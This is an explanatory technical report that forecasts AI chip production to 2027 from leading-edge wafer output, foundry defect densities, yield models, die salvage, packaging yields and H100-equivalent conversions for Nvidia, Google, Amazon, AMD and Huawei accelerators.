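# Forecasting AI chip production to 2027 from leading-edge wafer capacity and foundry yields

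## What are an AI chip, a wafer and an H100-equivalent?

An AI accelerator is a data-centre chip built for the calculations that train and run AI models. The main families are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Amazon's Trainium, AMD's Instinct and Huawei's Ascend. Most of these chips start as silicon wafers in the factories of one company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Because production is so concentrated, forecasters can use wafer output to estimate how much AI computing power the world can add in a year. They count the wafers that the most advanced factories complete, estimate how many go to AI, and then calculate the number of finished chips and their combined speed.

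Researchers who study AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will reach given abilities, want the figure because computing power limits how large a model a laboratory can train and how many experiments it can run. Governments want it for export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, and a forecast of each side's production is one test of whether the restrictions work. In 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power that year as Nvidia. Data centre planners use chip forecasts to estimate how much electricity they will need. According to the notes to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, a data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, so a million Nvidia H100s at 700 watts each need roughly 1.4 gigawatts.

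### From blank wafer to accelerator

A wafer is a thin disc sliced from a cylinder of very pure silicon, and advanced factories use wafers 300 mm across. Li (2023), in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, lists the next stages as deposition, resist, lithography, etch, ionization and packaging. The factory deposits a thin film on the wafer and coats it with resist, a light-sensitive layer. Lithography prints a pattern in the resist, etching carves that pattern into the film below, and a beam of ions changes how chosen regions of the silicon conduct electricity. The factory repeats this cycle layer by layer until it has built the transistors and the wiring above them.

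Lithography also limits the size of a die, a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. The machine projects light through a patterned mask, and its optics shrink the image onto the wafer. According to ASML, the Dutch maker of these machines, the system then moves the wafer slightly and prints another copy. Each exposure covers a limited area, so Epoch AI puts the largest possible die at about 850 mm². A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm². Dividing that by 850 mm² gives 83 dies, but the true number is lower because rectangular dies cannot completely fill a circle.

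Before cutting the wafer, the manufacturer tests each die with electrical probes. Some dies have defects that make them useless. Others have a fault in one block of circuits, and the manufacturer can switch off that block and still sell the die. A saw or laser then separates the dies.

To work as an accelerator, a bare die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies, and thousands of very short connections to that memory. Packaging provides those connections. TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a base layer with dense copper wiring. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of HBM in this way. People call both the die and the finished package a "chip", and a forecaster who confuses the two will count each Blackwell GPU twice.

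Producing an AI chip takes months. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, a companion database that traces sold accelerators back to the parts inside them, assumes lags of 12 weeks for logic wafers and 8 weeks for packaging and memory. At the end of September 2025, the logic wafers for some Blackwell chips were complete, but those chips had not yet used any packaging or memory. Because of these lags, much of the silicon that factories process in the last quarter of 2027 will reach buyers in 2028.

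### Who designs and who manufactures

A foundry manufactures chips that other companies design. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design accelerators but own no advanced factories. TSMC makes chips for them and sells none under its own name. Samsung and Intel design their own processors and also manufacture chips for other companies. In China, Huawei's HiSilicon unit designs the Ascend accelerators, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the country's leading foundry, makes a growing share of them.

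An accelerator's brand does not reliably show which foundry made its chips. Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers until export controls ended the relationship in late 2020, but a teardown cited by Epoch AI found TSMC logic dies in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading accelerator of 2025. Estimating SMIC's production from Huawei's sales that year would therefore overstate it.

### Why "5 nm" is not a length

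Foundries sell their manufacturing processes under names such as "5 nm" and "3 nm", which once matched dimensions on the chip but no longer do. Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense* (IEEE Spectrum, 2020) traces the names to two dimensions that used to be nearly equal: the length of a transistor's gate, the part that switches the current, and half the distance from one metal wire to the next. The two diverged in the mid-1990s. Transistors from the "130 nm" generation had 70 nm gates, and Intel's "22 nm" process of 2011 had 26 nm gates and a half-distance between wires of 40 nm. Paolo Gargini, an Intel veteran, told Moore that the number had "by then absolutely no meaning". TSMC's Philip Wong made the same point in a 2019 speech, reported by DV Hardware, in which he compared the numbers to the model names of cars. On TSMC's 5 nm process, neighbouring gates sit about 51 nm apart and the finest metal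 lines repeat every 28 nm.

A better yardstick is transistor density, in millions of transistors per square millimetre, though it also depends on which circuits are measured. Engineers usually take a weighted average of two common logic circuits, one simple and one complex. By that kind of measure, TSMC's N5 process reaches about 138 million. An array of on-chip memory made on the same process has the equivalent of 286 million, according to Moore. Density is therefore useful for ranking processes but a poor predictor of how many transistors a real accelerator will hold.

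### Which processes count as "5 nm or better"

A leading-edge wafer is a 300 mm logic wafer made on a 5 nm-class or finer process. The boundary is easy to draw for TSMC because it groups its processes into families. TSMC describes N4 as an enhanced version of N5, and N4's variants (N4P, N4X and N4C) follow compatible design rules. These "4 nm" processes matter a great deal to the count because Nvidia's H100 and GB200 both use one, according to the semiconductor industry site SemiWiki. TSMC says N5 entered volume production in 2020, N3 in 2022 and N2 in the last quarter of 2025.

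| Manufacturer | Inside the boundary | Outside | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | N5 and N4 family, N3 family, N2 family, A16 | N7, N7+, N6 | None |
| Samsung | 5 nm, 4 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm processes | 7 nm and older | None |
| Intel | Intel 4, Intel 3, 18A | Intel 7 and older | None |
| SMIC | None | N+1, N+2 | N+3 |

Samsung's first 5 nm process (about 127 million transistors per square millimetre) and Intel 4 (123 to 130 million) are both somewhat less dense than TSMC's N5, so "5 nm-class" covers a range of densities, and SMIC's N+3 might belong at the bottom of it. SMIC has published no roadmap that gives N+3 a nanometre number, and before anyone had taken a chip apart, observers guessed 5 nm, 6 nm or an improved 7 nm, according to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*. Press reports have continued to suggest 5 nm. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost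 advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) describes SMIC and others as aiming for the 7 nm "or even 5-nm performance level".

The physical evidence, however, suggests that SMIC's N+3 is a 7 nm-class process. TechInsights, which dissects chips, examined a Huawei phone processor made on N+3. Its report, *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), describes a scaled-up 7 nm process that is "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Six months later, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), from a rival laboratory, reached much the same view in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, calling N+3 SMIC's third-generation 7 nm process and matching its density to TSMC's N6. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* gives densities of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for N+3 and 107.7 million for N6. N+3 is therefore about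 5% denser than N6, which is not considered 5 nm-class, but 11% less dense than Samsung's first 5 nm process and 18% less dense than TSMC's N5. Tom's Hardware separately reported that N+3 is 38% less dense than Intel's 18A.

SMIC reached this density without extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the short-wavelength printing that TSMC uses and that export controls deny to China. It prints its finest layers in several passes with older machines, which adds cost and chances for error. N+3 still belongs outside the boundary, so SMIC's accelerator wafers are best counted in a separate calculation. SMIC's next process, N+4, could come close to N5 in density, but Epoch AI expects Huawei's accelerators to move to it only with the Ascend 970 in late 2028, too late to affect a forecast for 2027.

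Others define "advanced" chips differently, so their wafer counts cannot be combined with TSMC's. KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, which relies on unnamed sources, reports that China aims to increase output from fewer than 20,000 wafers to 100,000. The target covers "relatively advanced" chips, and the story counts 10 nm and 7 nm processes as advanced.

### The H100-equivalent

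An H100-equivalent (H100e) is a unit of computing power equal to the peak number of dense 8-bit operations one Nvidia H100 can perform per second. Epoch AI counts Google's TPU v7 as about 2.3 H100e, so a million TPU v7s equal about 2.3 million H100e.

"Dense" excludes the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros, and "8-bit" refers to the size of the numbers in the calculation. The H100 became the reference because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The unit is needed because accelerators differ so much that a count of chips can mislead badly. For 2026 Epoch AI expects 1.5 million Ascend chips from Huawei and 5.9 million GPUs from Nvidia, a ratio of about one to four. In H100e the totals are 880,000 and 23 million, or about one to 26. (Those two totals come from a slightly different measure, which multiplies operations by the number of bits in each.)

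H100-equivalents (H100e) measure theoretical peak performance. How much of that peak a user gets depends on memory speed, software and the links between chips. Epoch AI thinks the H100e figures overstate Huawei's real position because its software is less mature.

### The method as one equation

With these terms the forecast takes a single line:

$$\text{H100e per year} = \text{leading-edge wafers} \times \text{AI share} \times \frac{\text{good dies per wafer}}{\text{dies per accelerator}} \times \text{packaging yield} \times \text{H100e per accelerator}$$

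| Term | Meaning | How well known |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers | 300 mm wafers completed in the year at a 5 nm-class process or finer | Fairly well for TSMC's recent past, less well for future years |
| AI share | Fraction of those wafers used for accelerator dies, leaving out host processors and networking chips | Loosely; analysts infer it from chip sales |
| Good dies per wafer | Dies that the maker can sell, including those with faulty parts switched off | Die size is measurable; yield is a commercial secret |
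| Dies per accelerator | Logic dies in one finished package | Almost exactly, from published designs |
| Packaging yield | Fraction of accelerators that survive assembly with their memory and base layer | Poorly; companies seldom publish it |
| H100e per accelerator | Peak 8-bit speed relative to an H100 | Well for each model, less well for the future mix of models |

As an illustration with made-up round numbers, suppose that a foundry completes 10,000 leading-edge wafers in a year and that 20% of them carry accelerator dies. At 60 good dies per wafer, those 2,000 wafers give 120,000 dies, enough for 60,000 accelerators with two dies each. With a packaging yield of 95%, 57,000 of them work. If each is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, the year's production is 142,500 H100e.

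Forecasters do this calculation separately for each accelerator model and add up the results, because models differ in die size, yield and speed. Newer designs make it harder to convert a count of dies into a count of accelerators. Nvidia's Rubin, for example, moves its input and output circuits onto separate small dies, so an accelerator no longer contains only identical dies.

Because the terms are multiplied together, their errors compound. Dies per accelerator is nearly certain, but if each of the other five terms were 10% too high, the result would be 61% too high. Independent errors would partly cancel, leaving a typical error closer to 22%, but there is little reason to expect independence because several of the terms are often based on reports from the same few analysts. Even for chips already sold, most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's sales database span a factor of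 about two from bottom to top, and a forecast for 2027 can hardly be more precise.

Epoch AI's published wafer estimates come from running nearly the same equation backwards. Epoch AI starts with accelerator sales and divides by assumed yields and dies per wafer to estimate how many wafers were used. If a forecaster put those estimates back into the equation, the result would match Epoch AI's sales figures, but the match would not test the equation. A test needs wafer figures from another source, such as a foundry's accounts or its equipment orders.

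The equation also assumes that there is enough packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for every good die. Epoch AI regards both as bottlenecks alongside logic wafers. If either runs short, the result is an upper limit on production rather than an estimate.

### Capacity and output, production and stock

A factory's capacity is the number of wafers it could process in a month, and its output is the number it completes. Reports of factory plans often mix the two. In the KrASIA story, for example, the sources describe an effort to expand capacity, but the target is a figure for output. The equation uses output, so a forecaster who starts from capacity has to make two corrections. The first is for idle machines, since a factory running at 90% of capacity completes only 90% of the wafers it could. The second is for growth during the year. A foundry that expands steadily from 100,000 wafers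 a month in January to 140,000 in December averages 120,000 a month, or 1.44 million over the year. Multiplying the December figure by twelve gives 1.68 million, which is 17% too high.

Production is the H100e made in one year, and stock is the total that has accumulated and still works. The equation gives production. The stock is the sum of each year's production minus the chips that owners have retired. Epoch AI skips the subtraction because it considers old chips a small part of a fast-growing total, and the arithmetic supports this. If production multiplies by a factor *g* every year, retiring every chip more than two years old would remove 1/*g*² of everything ever produced, which is a quarter when production doubles annually and a ninth when it triples. A delivered chip may also wait for a building and a power supply, so the computing power in use at any moment is smaller than the stock.

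## How many working chips does one wafer give?

The logic die of an H100 covers 814 mm², close to the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 60 such dies. If Nvidia sold only flawless dies, each wafer would supply about 28 at the defect rate TSMC showed for its 5 nm process in 2020. Nvidia also sells dies with a few faulty cores, which probably raises the number to around 40. That estimate is much less certain than the count of 60, which depends mostly on the dimensions of the die and wafer.

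### Fitting rectangles on a circle

The usual formula for the number of whole dies on a wafer is

$$N = \frac{\pi d^2}{4S} - \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{2S}}$$

where *N* is the number of whole dies, *d* is the diameter of the usable part of the wafer and *S* is the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the circle by the area of the die. The second removes the incomplete dies around the rim: π*d* is the circumference, and √(2*S*) is the diagonal of a square die.

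The usable part is smaller than the wafer because factories struggle to control the thickness of films near the edge. In the notes to its chip components database, Epoch AI leaves out the outermost 3 mm, which reduces the diameter from 300 mm to 294 mm. For the H100 this gives

$$N = \frac{\pi \times 294^2}{4 \times 814} - \frac{\pi \times 294}{\sqrt{2 \times 814}} = 83.4 - 22.9 = 60.5$$

or 60 whole dies. With no margin at the edge the answer would be 63. The rim costs the H100 27% of the dies that the wafer's area would otherwise allow. A die of 100 mm², roughly the size of a phone processor, loses less than 10%, so large dies start with a handicap before any defect appears.

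The formula is an approximation, since the true count depends on the die's shape and on how the grid sits on the wafer. The TechInsights die calculator therefore takes height and width as separate inputs, along with the width of the "streets" where the saw cuts and the number of sites that the factory reserves for testing. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) gives the largest possible exposure as 26 mm by 33 mm. If the H100 die is the full 26 mm wide, it must be 31.3 mm tall, and a grid centred on one die then fits 67 whole dies inside the 294 mm circle. The standard figure of 60 could therefore be about a tenth too low, but this report uses it because it is conservative and doesn't require guessing the die's shape.

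### From defects to yield

*Yield Modeling and Analysis* (Leachman, 2014), a set of Berkeley lecture notes, separates line yield from die yield. Line yield accounts for whole wafers lost because they break or go through the wrong process step, while die yield accounts for bad dies on finished wafers. A forecast that starts from completed wafers already excludes line losses, so only die yield matters here.

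The simplest model assumes that defects land at random and that a single one kills a die. The number of defects on a die then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of finding none is

$$Y = e^{-AD_0}$$

Here *Y* is the defect-free yield (the fraction of dies with no defects), *A* is the die area in square centimetres, *D*₀ is the defect density (the average number of killer defects per square centimetre), and *e* is about 2.718. The H100 die has an area of 8.14 cm². At 0.1 defects per cm², the average die has 0.814 defects and the defect-free yield is 44%, or 27 dies out of 60.

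Defects tend to cluster, which raises yield. At 0.1 defects per cm², the 60 H100 dies on a wafer have about 49 defects in total. Two defects on the same die spoil only one die, so the more the defects cluster, the more dies have none. The Poisson model doesn't account for clustering, so it underestimates the yield of large dies.

B. T. Murphy of Bell Labs dealt with the problem by letting the defect density itself vary. If *f*(*D*) describes how often each density *D* occurs, the expected yield is the Poisson yield averaged over all of them:

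$$Y = \int_0^\infty e^{-AD} f(D)\, dD$$

Murphy's model uses a triangular distribution that starts at zero, peaks at *D*₀ and ends at 2*D*₀. The integral then becomes

$$Y = \left(\frac{1 - e^{-AD_0}}{AD_0}\right)^2$$

which gives 47% for the H100, or 28 dies.

A third model, the negative binomial, replaces the triangle with a gamma distribution, whose shape can vary:

$$Y = \left(1 + \frac{AD_0}{\alpha}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

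The lower the cluster parameter α, the more strongly defects bunch together. A factory can estimate α from its inspection data as μ²/(σ² − μ), where μ is the mean number of defects per die and σ is the standard deviation. When α is above about 10, the model behaves like the Poisson model, and at 5 it closely follows Murphy's model. With α = 2, which is fairly strong clustering, the H100's defect-free yield is 51%, or 30 dies per wafer.

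All three models depend only on the product of area and defect density. They agree while that product is small and separate as it grows:

| Die and defect density | Defects per die | Poisson | Murphy | Negative binomial (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mm² at 0.1 per cm² | 0.10 | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.7% |
| 400 mm² at 0.1 per cm² | 0.40 | 67.0% | 67.9% | 69.4% |
| 814 mm² at 0.1 per cm² | 0.81 | 44.3% | 46.8% | 50.5% |
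| 814 mm² at 0.2 per cm² | 1.63 | 19.6% | 24.4% | 30.4% |

The choice of yield model hardly matters for a phone processor, but for an H100 on a process with 0.2 defects per cm², it changes the estimate from 12 to 18 flawless dies per wafer. For the extreme case of ten expected defects per die, GlobalSino's online reference work *Electron microscopy* lists yields from practically zero under a Poisson model to 22% under a negative binomial model with very strong clustering. No one would sell a chip with a yield like that, but the gap shows that the estimate depends heavily on the assumed clustering when dies are large or a process is new.

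Leachman considers the Poisson model accurate for dies up to about 0.25 cm² or with fewer than one expected defect each. The H100 has fewer than one expected defect per die, but its area is more than thirty times that limit. He thinks the negative binomial model may be the most accurate for large dies if there is data to estimate α. Outsiders don't have that data and commonly use Murphy's formula instead, so the calculations below use it too.

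Analysts also use these formulas to estimate defect density from a reported yield, and the estimate depends on the model. If half of all H100 dies were flawless, the defect density would be 0.085 per cm² under the Poisson model, 0.091 under Murphy and about 0.10 under the negative binomial with α = 2. In the Bose–Einstein model, defect density is measured per critical layer of the chip, so its values are not comparable with these. A published defect density is therefore hard to use precisely unless the publisher also names the model.

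Some dies fail for reasons other than stray defects, such as an unevenly deposited film or a bad batch. Leachman accounts for these failures by multiplying the random yield by a separate "systematic" yield. In his worked example, based on 755 wafers, the average die yield was 43.1%, which he splits into a random yield of 51.8% and a systematic yield of 83.2%. He and Neil Berglund surveyed five chipmakers in 2002 and 2003 and found that systematic losses were about as large as random ones. The survey covered processes from 350 nm to 180 nm, so its proportions may not hold for N5 or N3. A die without defects can still run too slowly to sell. IEEE's *Integrated circuit yield* adds parametric yield, the fraction of dies that meet their speed and electrical specifications.

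Deducting another 5% or 10% for such losses could count some bad dies twice, because *D*₀ may already account for part of the loss. Factories usually infer the defect density from how yield falls as area grows, and Leachman points out that this method counts part of the edge loss as defects.

### What TSMC has disclosed

The value of 0.1 defects per cm² comes from TSMC, but it is six years old. At its symposium in August 2020, TSMC showed a plot of N5's defect density over time. Cutress (2020), in *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*, read the value at that time as 0.10 to 0.11 and reported that TSMC expected to go below 0.10 in the following quarter. The older N7 process had reached 0.09 three quarters after it entered high-volume production.

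Cutress suggests that extreme-ultraviolet lithography explains part of N5's good start, because one exposure can replace four steps with the older light. In the Poisson model, the defect densities of separate steps add up, so removing a step also removes its defects.

TSMC showed the plot about a year and a half before Nvidia announced the H100, which uses a customised version of the same process family. Defect densities usually fall as a factory gains experience, so the N5 family's is probably below 0.1 today, though how far below is unknown. A forecast of working Blackwell chips that uses 0.1 is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

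For N3 and N2, TSMC has offered comparisons of defect density instead of numbers. In April 2025, two quarters before N2 was due to enter mass production, it showed defect curves for four process generations without absolute values. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*, the company said that N2 had fewer defects than N3, N5 and N7 at the same stage. But the article describes the chart as showing N2 starting above N5 and then falling along much the same path as N3. TechPowerUp, relaying a report from the Taiwanese newspaper Ctee, described N2 as comparable to the 5 nm family and better than 3 nm and 7 nm. TSMC's claim and TechPowerUp's account agree on N3 but not on N5, so the safest reading is that N2 had fewer defects than N3 and about as many as N5.

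Later statements are consistent with this. In April 2026, with N2 in production, TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) reported TSMC's claim that N2's yield was improving faster than N3's had. A TSMC press release (2026) mentions "strong yield performance" for the 2 nm family, and TSMC's 2025 annual report describes excellent progress in yield, but neither includes a figure.

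*Dr. Cliff Hou and the TSMC N2 Process Technology* (Nenni, 2026) summarizes the executive's talk at the April symposium. TSMC expected to ship six times as many chips with dies over 500 mm² in 2026 as in 2022, and it reported steady improvement in their yield and defect density. Evidence about large dies is more useful for forecasting AI chips, because a process that yields well for small phone chips can yield very poorly for accelerators. Hou also said that TSMC's factories abroad achieve yields comparable to those in Taiwan. If so, the forecast needs no separate yield discount for wafers from Arizona.

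All of this comes from a company with capacity to sell. Its customers see the real yields, which limits how far it can exaggerate, but it chooses which comparisons to show. It also says that N2 beats N3 "at the same stage" without giving a defect density for either.

Epoch AI puts typical die yields on advanced processes at 50–85%, with larger dies near the low end. It draws its yields and other chip specifications from public documents, analyst reports and the press; neither TSMC nor the chip designers disclosed them. The range is best treated as an informed guess at the share of dies that Nvidia and its competitors can sell. Unlike the values in the table above, it includes imperfect dies that pass their tests.

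### Selling dies with faulty cores

Every H100 ships with part of its silicon switched off. The full die has 144 cores, according to NVIDIA (2022), which calls them streaming multiprocessors. The SXM5 module, the version in most AI servers, uses 132 of them, and the PCIe card uses 114. Both versions also use only 50 of the die's 60 megabytes of cache and five of the six memory stacks it could support.

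The Next Platform's *Deep Dive Into Nvidia’s “Hopper” GPU Architecture* explains that Nvidia does this "to get respectable yields". A die with three broken cores becomes a normal H100 once Nvidia switches off those three and nine healthy ones. The practice, known as salvage, has a price, since even a flawless die gives up 12 of its 144 cores. That is 8.3% of the total. (The Next Platform puts it at 12.5%, which appears to be a slip.)

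The yield formulas can be adapted to estimate what Nvidia gains. Let *f* be the fraction of the die's area made up of blocks that Nvidia can switch off. The cores come in pairs, so suppose that a defect in one of these blocks costs a whole pair. The SXM5 version has six pairs to spare. With fewer than one defect expected per die, a die will very rarely run out of spares, and nearly all the unsaleable dies will be those with a defect somewhere else, in the remaining area (1 − *f*)*A*. The saleable yield is therefore roughly Murphy's formula with that smaller area:

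$$Y_{\text{saleable}} \approx \left(\frac{1 - e^{-(1-f)AD_0}}{(1-f)AD_0}\right)^2$$

Nvidia does not publish *f*. At 0.1 defects per cm², the results for 60 H100 dies are:

| Fraction of die area that tolerates a defect | Saleable yield | Saleable dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 28 |
| A quarter | 56% | 34 |
| Half | 67% | 40 |
| Three quarters | 82% | 49 |

Cores and cache take up much of a GPU, which suggests a fraction of at least half. But some defects inside a core, such as a short circuit in the power supply, may disable the whole die even when the core is expendable. Half is a reasonable middle value and gives the estimate of 40 dies. On that assumption, salvage raises the number of saleable dies by 44% but disables 8.3% of each die's cores, so the wafer provides about a third more computing power than it would if Nvidia sold only defect-free dies.

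Dies with fewer than 132 working cores may still be usable in the PCIe card. The card's peak 8-bit speed was 80% of the SXM5 version's in Nvidia's preliminary specifications, so counting every saleable die as one full H100 will slightly overstate the total.

### The figure of 28 H100s per wafer

Forecasters often have to choose a single number for working chips per wafer. In a 2024 study of whether AI training could keep growing at its recent pace until 2030, Epoch AI assumed "28 H100 dies per wafer after accounting for defects" to estimate how much of TSMC's capacity Nvidia needed. At that rate, two million H100s would take about 71,000 wafers, or 4.6% of a year's output from the 5 nm family at early 2024 production levels.

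The estimate of about 28 working dies per wafer almost exactly matches what Murphy's formula gives for flawless dies at 0.1 defects per cm² (60 × 46.8% = 28.1). It looks low once salvaged dies, which are usable despite defects, are counted. It is also just below the 30 to 51 dies implied by Epoch AI's later yield range of 50–85%. Epoch AI places large dies towards the bottom of that range, so the range supports a figure in the thirties about as well as it supports 40.

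The 28 may instead refer to packaging wafers. A note elsewhere in the same study uses the figure to explain TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, which the industry also measures in wafers per month. CoWoS wafers are separate from logic wafers and carry interposers, the base layers that connect logic to memory. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Expansion*, the packager attaches the chips and then cuts the wafer into individual packages. Each H100 package takes up much more room than the logic die alone, so fewer fit on a wafer.

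How many fit is easy to check. Patel and colleagues describe the package as one 814 mm² GPU die surrounded by six memory positions, one of which may hold a blank piece of silicon for support. At Epoch AI's standard footprint of 11 mm by 11 mm for each memory stack, the chips cover

$$814 + 6 \times 121 = 1{,}540 \text{ mm}^2$$

and the dies-per-wafer formula gives 27 packages with a 3 mm edge or 28 without one. Real packages need gaps between the chips. If these add 10% to the area, the count drops to 24.

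So 28 is a plausible count of flawless logic dies per wafer and also, give or take a few, of packages on a CoWoS wafer. The arithmetic cannot settle which count the study's figure represents. The study's explicit reference to defects favours logic dies, because the GPU die's defect rate does not affect how many packages fit on an interposer wafer. If the figure did come from packaging, its closeness to the logic-die count is a coincidence.

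Either way, the error does little harm to the study's argument. At 40 dies per wafer, two million H100s need 50,000 wafers (3.2% of the 5 nm family's output) instead of 71,000. The study concluded that wafers were not the main limit on GPU production in 2024, and a higher yield strengthens that conclusion. But a supply forecast that multiplies the number of wafers by 28 when the true figure is 40 will underestimate production by 30%.

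### From good dies to finished accelerators

Blackwell and its upgraded version, Blackwell Ultra, need two logic dies each. According to a magazine article on Readly (2024), written before the die size was known, Blackwell has 208 billion transistors on a 4 nm-class process that packs them only slightly more densely than the H100's. The article puts the practical limit for a die at 800 to 858 mm², and the H100's 80 billion transistors already fill 814 mm², so Nvidia could not have made Blackwell as one die and joined two instead. If each Blackwell die is 830 mm², near the middle of that range, one wafer holds 59 whole dies.

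A two-die design depends on testing the dies before assembly. With a saleable yield of 67%, 59 dies give about 40 good ones, which make 20 pairs. If the packager joined untested dies at random, both dies would be good in only 45% of pairs, and the wafer would give 13 working pairs.

More chips are lost in packaging. A failure at this stage usually wastes the logic dies and the memory attached to them, which for a Blackwell means two good dies and eight stacks of memory. Epoch AI estimates packaging yields of 95–99% for CoWoS-S, the older version of TSMC's packaging process, which the H100 uses. Blackwell needs a newer version, CoWoS-L, in which small silicon bridges link the dies. Its yields were lower at first. A change to one of the masks fixed the main problem by late 2024, but Epoch AI still assumes slightly lower yields for CoWoS-L than for CoWoS-S.

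TSMC's own figures are higher. In May 2026, Yuan Li-pen, a vice president, put the yield of its largest CoWoS package at more than 98%, according to Chang and Chao's *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (2026). The package measures 5.5 reticles (full-size exposures), or about 4,700 mm² at the 858 mm² per reticle given in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. Three months later, Jun He, another vice president, said that yields were consistently above 98% across several customers' AI products. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026) reported his statement, but its headline slightly overstates it, since Jun He mentioned 99% only as the best result in some cases.

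Neither report explains which losses the figure covers, and some accelerators may fail in later tests or during server assembly. A packaging yield of 97% for Blackwell Ultra allows for a little of this. From one wafer, at 0.1 defects per cm² and with half of each die able to tolerate a defect, the calculation is

$$\frac{59 \times 0.67}{2} \times 0.97 \approx 19 \text{ accelerators}$$

The result moves as follows when the defect density halves or doubles:

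| Defects per cm² | Saleable yield | Accelerators per wafer | Accelerators if Nvidia sold only flawless dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 82% | 23 | 19 |
| 0.10 | 67% | 19 | 13 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 13 | 7 |

Halving the defect density increases output by 22%, and doubling it reduces output by 31%. If faulty cores could not be switched off to salvage chips, the increase would be 45% and the reduction 48%. Salvage therefore makes production, and forecasts of it, much less sensitive to defect density, which outsiders cannot see.

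Packaging yield matters less within its likely range. Raising it from 95% to 99% adds less than one accelerator per wafer. It would matter more with a less mature process. At 90%, the yield press reports gave for Intel's competing EMIB-T technology, the same wafer would give 18 accelerators.

Die yield is therefore the main source of uncertainty. Epoch AI's full range of 50–85% gives 14 to 24 Blackwell Ultras per wafer. The yield of a mature 5 nm-class process is probably in the upper half of that range, because TSMC has had since 2020 to bring the defect density below 0.1.

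The evidence for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, is weaker. TSMC makes Rubin's large compute dies on a 3 nm process, N3, for which no absolute defect density is public. The rows for defect densities from 0.05 to 0.20 are a sensible range to test for these dies. If N3 had twice the defect density of N5, a wafer of Rubin compute dies would supply about a third fewer accelerators than a wafer of Blackwell dies of the same size. The small input and output dies need a separate count because they come from other parts of a wafer or from different wafers.

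## How much computing power does a wafer carry?

With the yields worked out above, a wafer of H100 dies supplies about 39 H100e, a wafer of Blackwell dies about 48, and a wafer of Rubin compute dies perhaps 170. The step from Blackwell to Rubin raises the computing power of each wafer faster than any foundry could raise its wafer output. A forecast for 2027 therefore depends at least as much on which chips the factories make as on how many wafers they complete. The average wafer supplies 85 H100e if Rubin takes 30% of Nvidia's wafers and Blackwell the rest, and 133 if Rubin takes 70%.

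Google's chips show the same effect on a smaller scale. Broadcom handles the physical design of Google's TPUs and orders them from TSMC. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 65% more than in the second. Their combined computing power grew more, doubling to 2 million H100e, because the newer chips were faster. That averages 2.5 H100e per chip, slightly above the TPU v7's 2.3, so the shipments may already have included its successor, though rounding could also explain the difference.

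### Rating each chip

The conversion for a single accelerator is one division:

$$\text{H100e per accelerator} = \frac{\text{peak dense 8-bit operations per second}}{1{,}979 \text{ trillion}}$$

To convert a chip's speed to H100 equivalents (H100e), we divide it by Nvidia's dense rating for the SXM5 version of the H100. Nvidia often advertises the speed a chip reaches when it skips zeros, which is twice its dense speed. Dividing the GB200's advertised 10,000 trillion operations per second by the H100's dense rating therefore gives 5 H100e instead of the correct 2.5.

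The same silicon can also have several ratings. Epoch AI notes that Blackwell GPUs in GB200 and GB300 systems, which pair them with Nvidia's own CPUs, have ratings 10% higher than standalone B200s and B300s. The difference is larger for the H20, which Nvidia built from the H100's die but slowed down to comply with US export rules. Its rating of 296 trillion operations per second makes it worth only 0.15 H100e. Epoch AI cites an analyst estimate that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024. Those chips would have used as many dies as a million H100s but added only about 150,000 H100e.

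The table below applies the conversion to the main accelerators. The speeds are the makers' own ratings. The last column assumes 0.1 defects per cm², a die with half its area able to tolerate a defect, and a packaging yield of 97%.

| Accelerator | Process | Compute dies | Dense 8-bit speed (trillion per second) | H100e per chip | H100e per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | TSMC 5 nm-class | 1 × 814 mm² | 1,979 | 1.0 | 39 |
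| Nvidia B200 (in GB200) | TSMC 5 nm-class | 2 × 830 mm² (assumed) | 5,000 | 2.5 | 48 |
| Nvidia B300 (in GB300) | TSMC 5 nm-class | 2 × 830 mm² (assumed) | 5,000 | 2.5 | 48 |
| Nvidia Rubin | TSMC 3 nm-class | 2 × 830 mm² (assumed) | 17,500 | 8.8 | 170 |
| Google TPU v7 | TSMC 3 nm-class | 2, area undisclosed | 4,614 | 2.3 | At least 42 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | TSMC 3 nm-class | 2, area undisclosed | 2,517 | 1.3 | At least 23 |
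| AMD MI355X (MI350 series) | TSMC 3 nm-class | 8 × 115 mm² (assumed) | 5,033 | 2.5 | 154 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | SMIC 7 nm-class | Undisclosed | 1,000 | 0.5 | Unknown |

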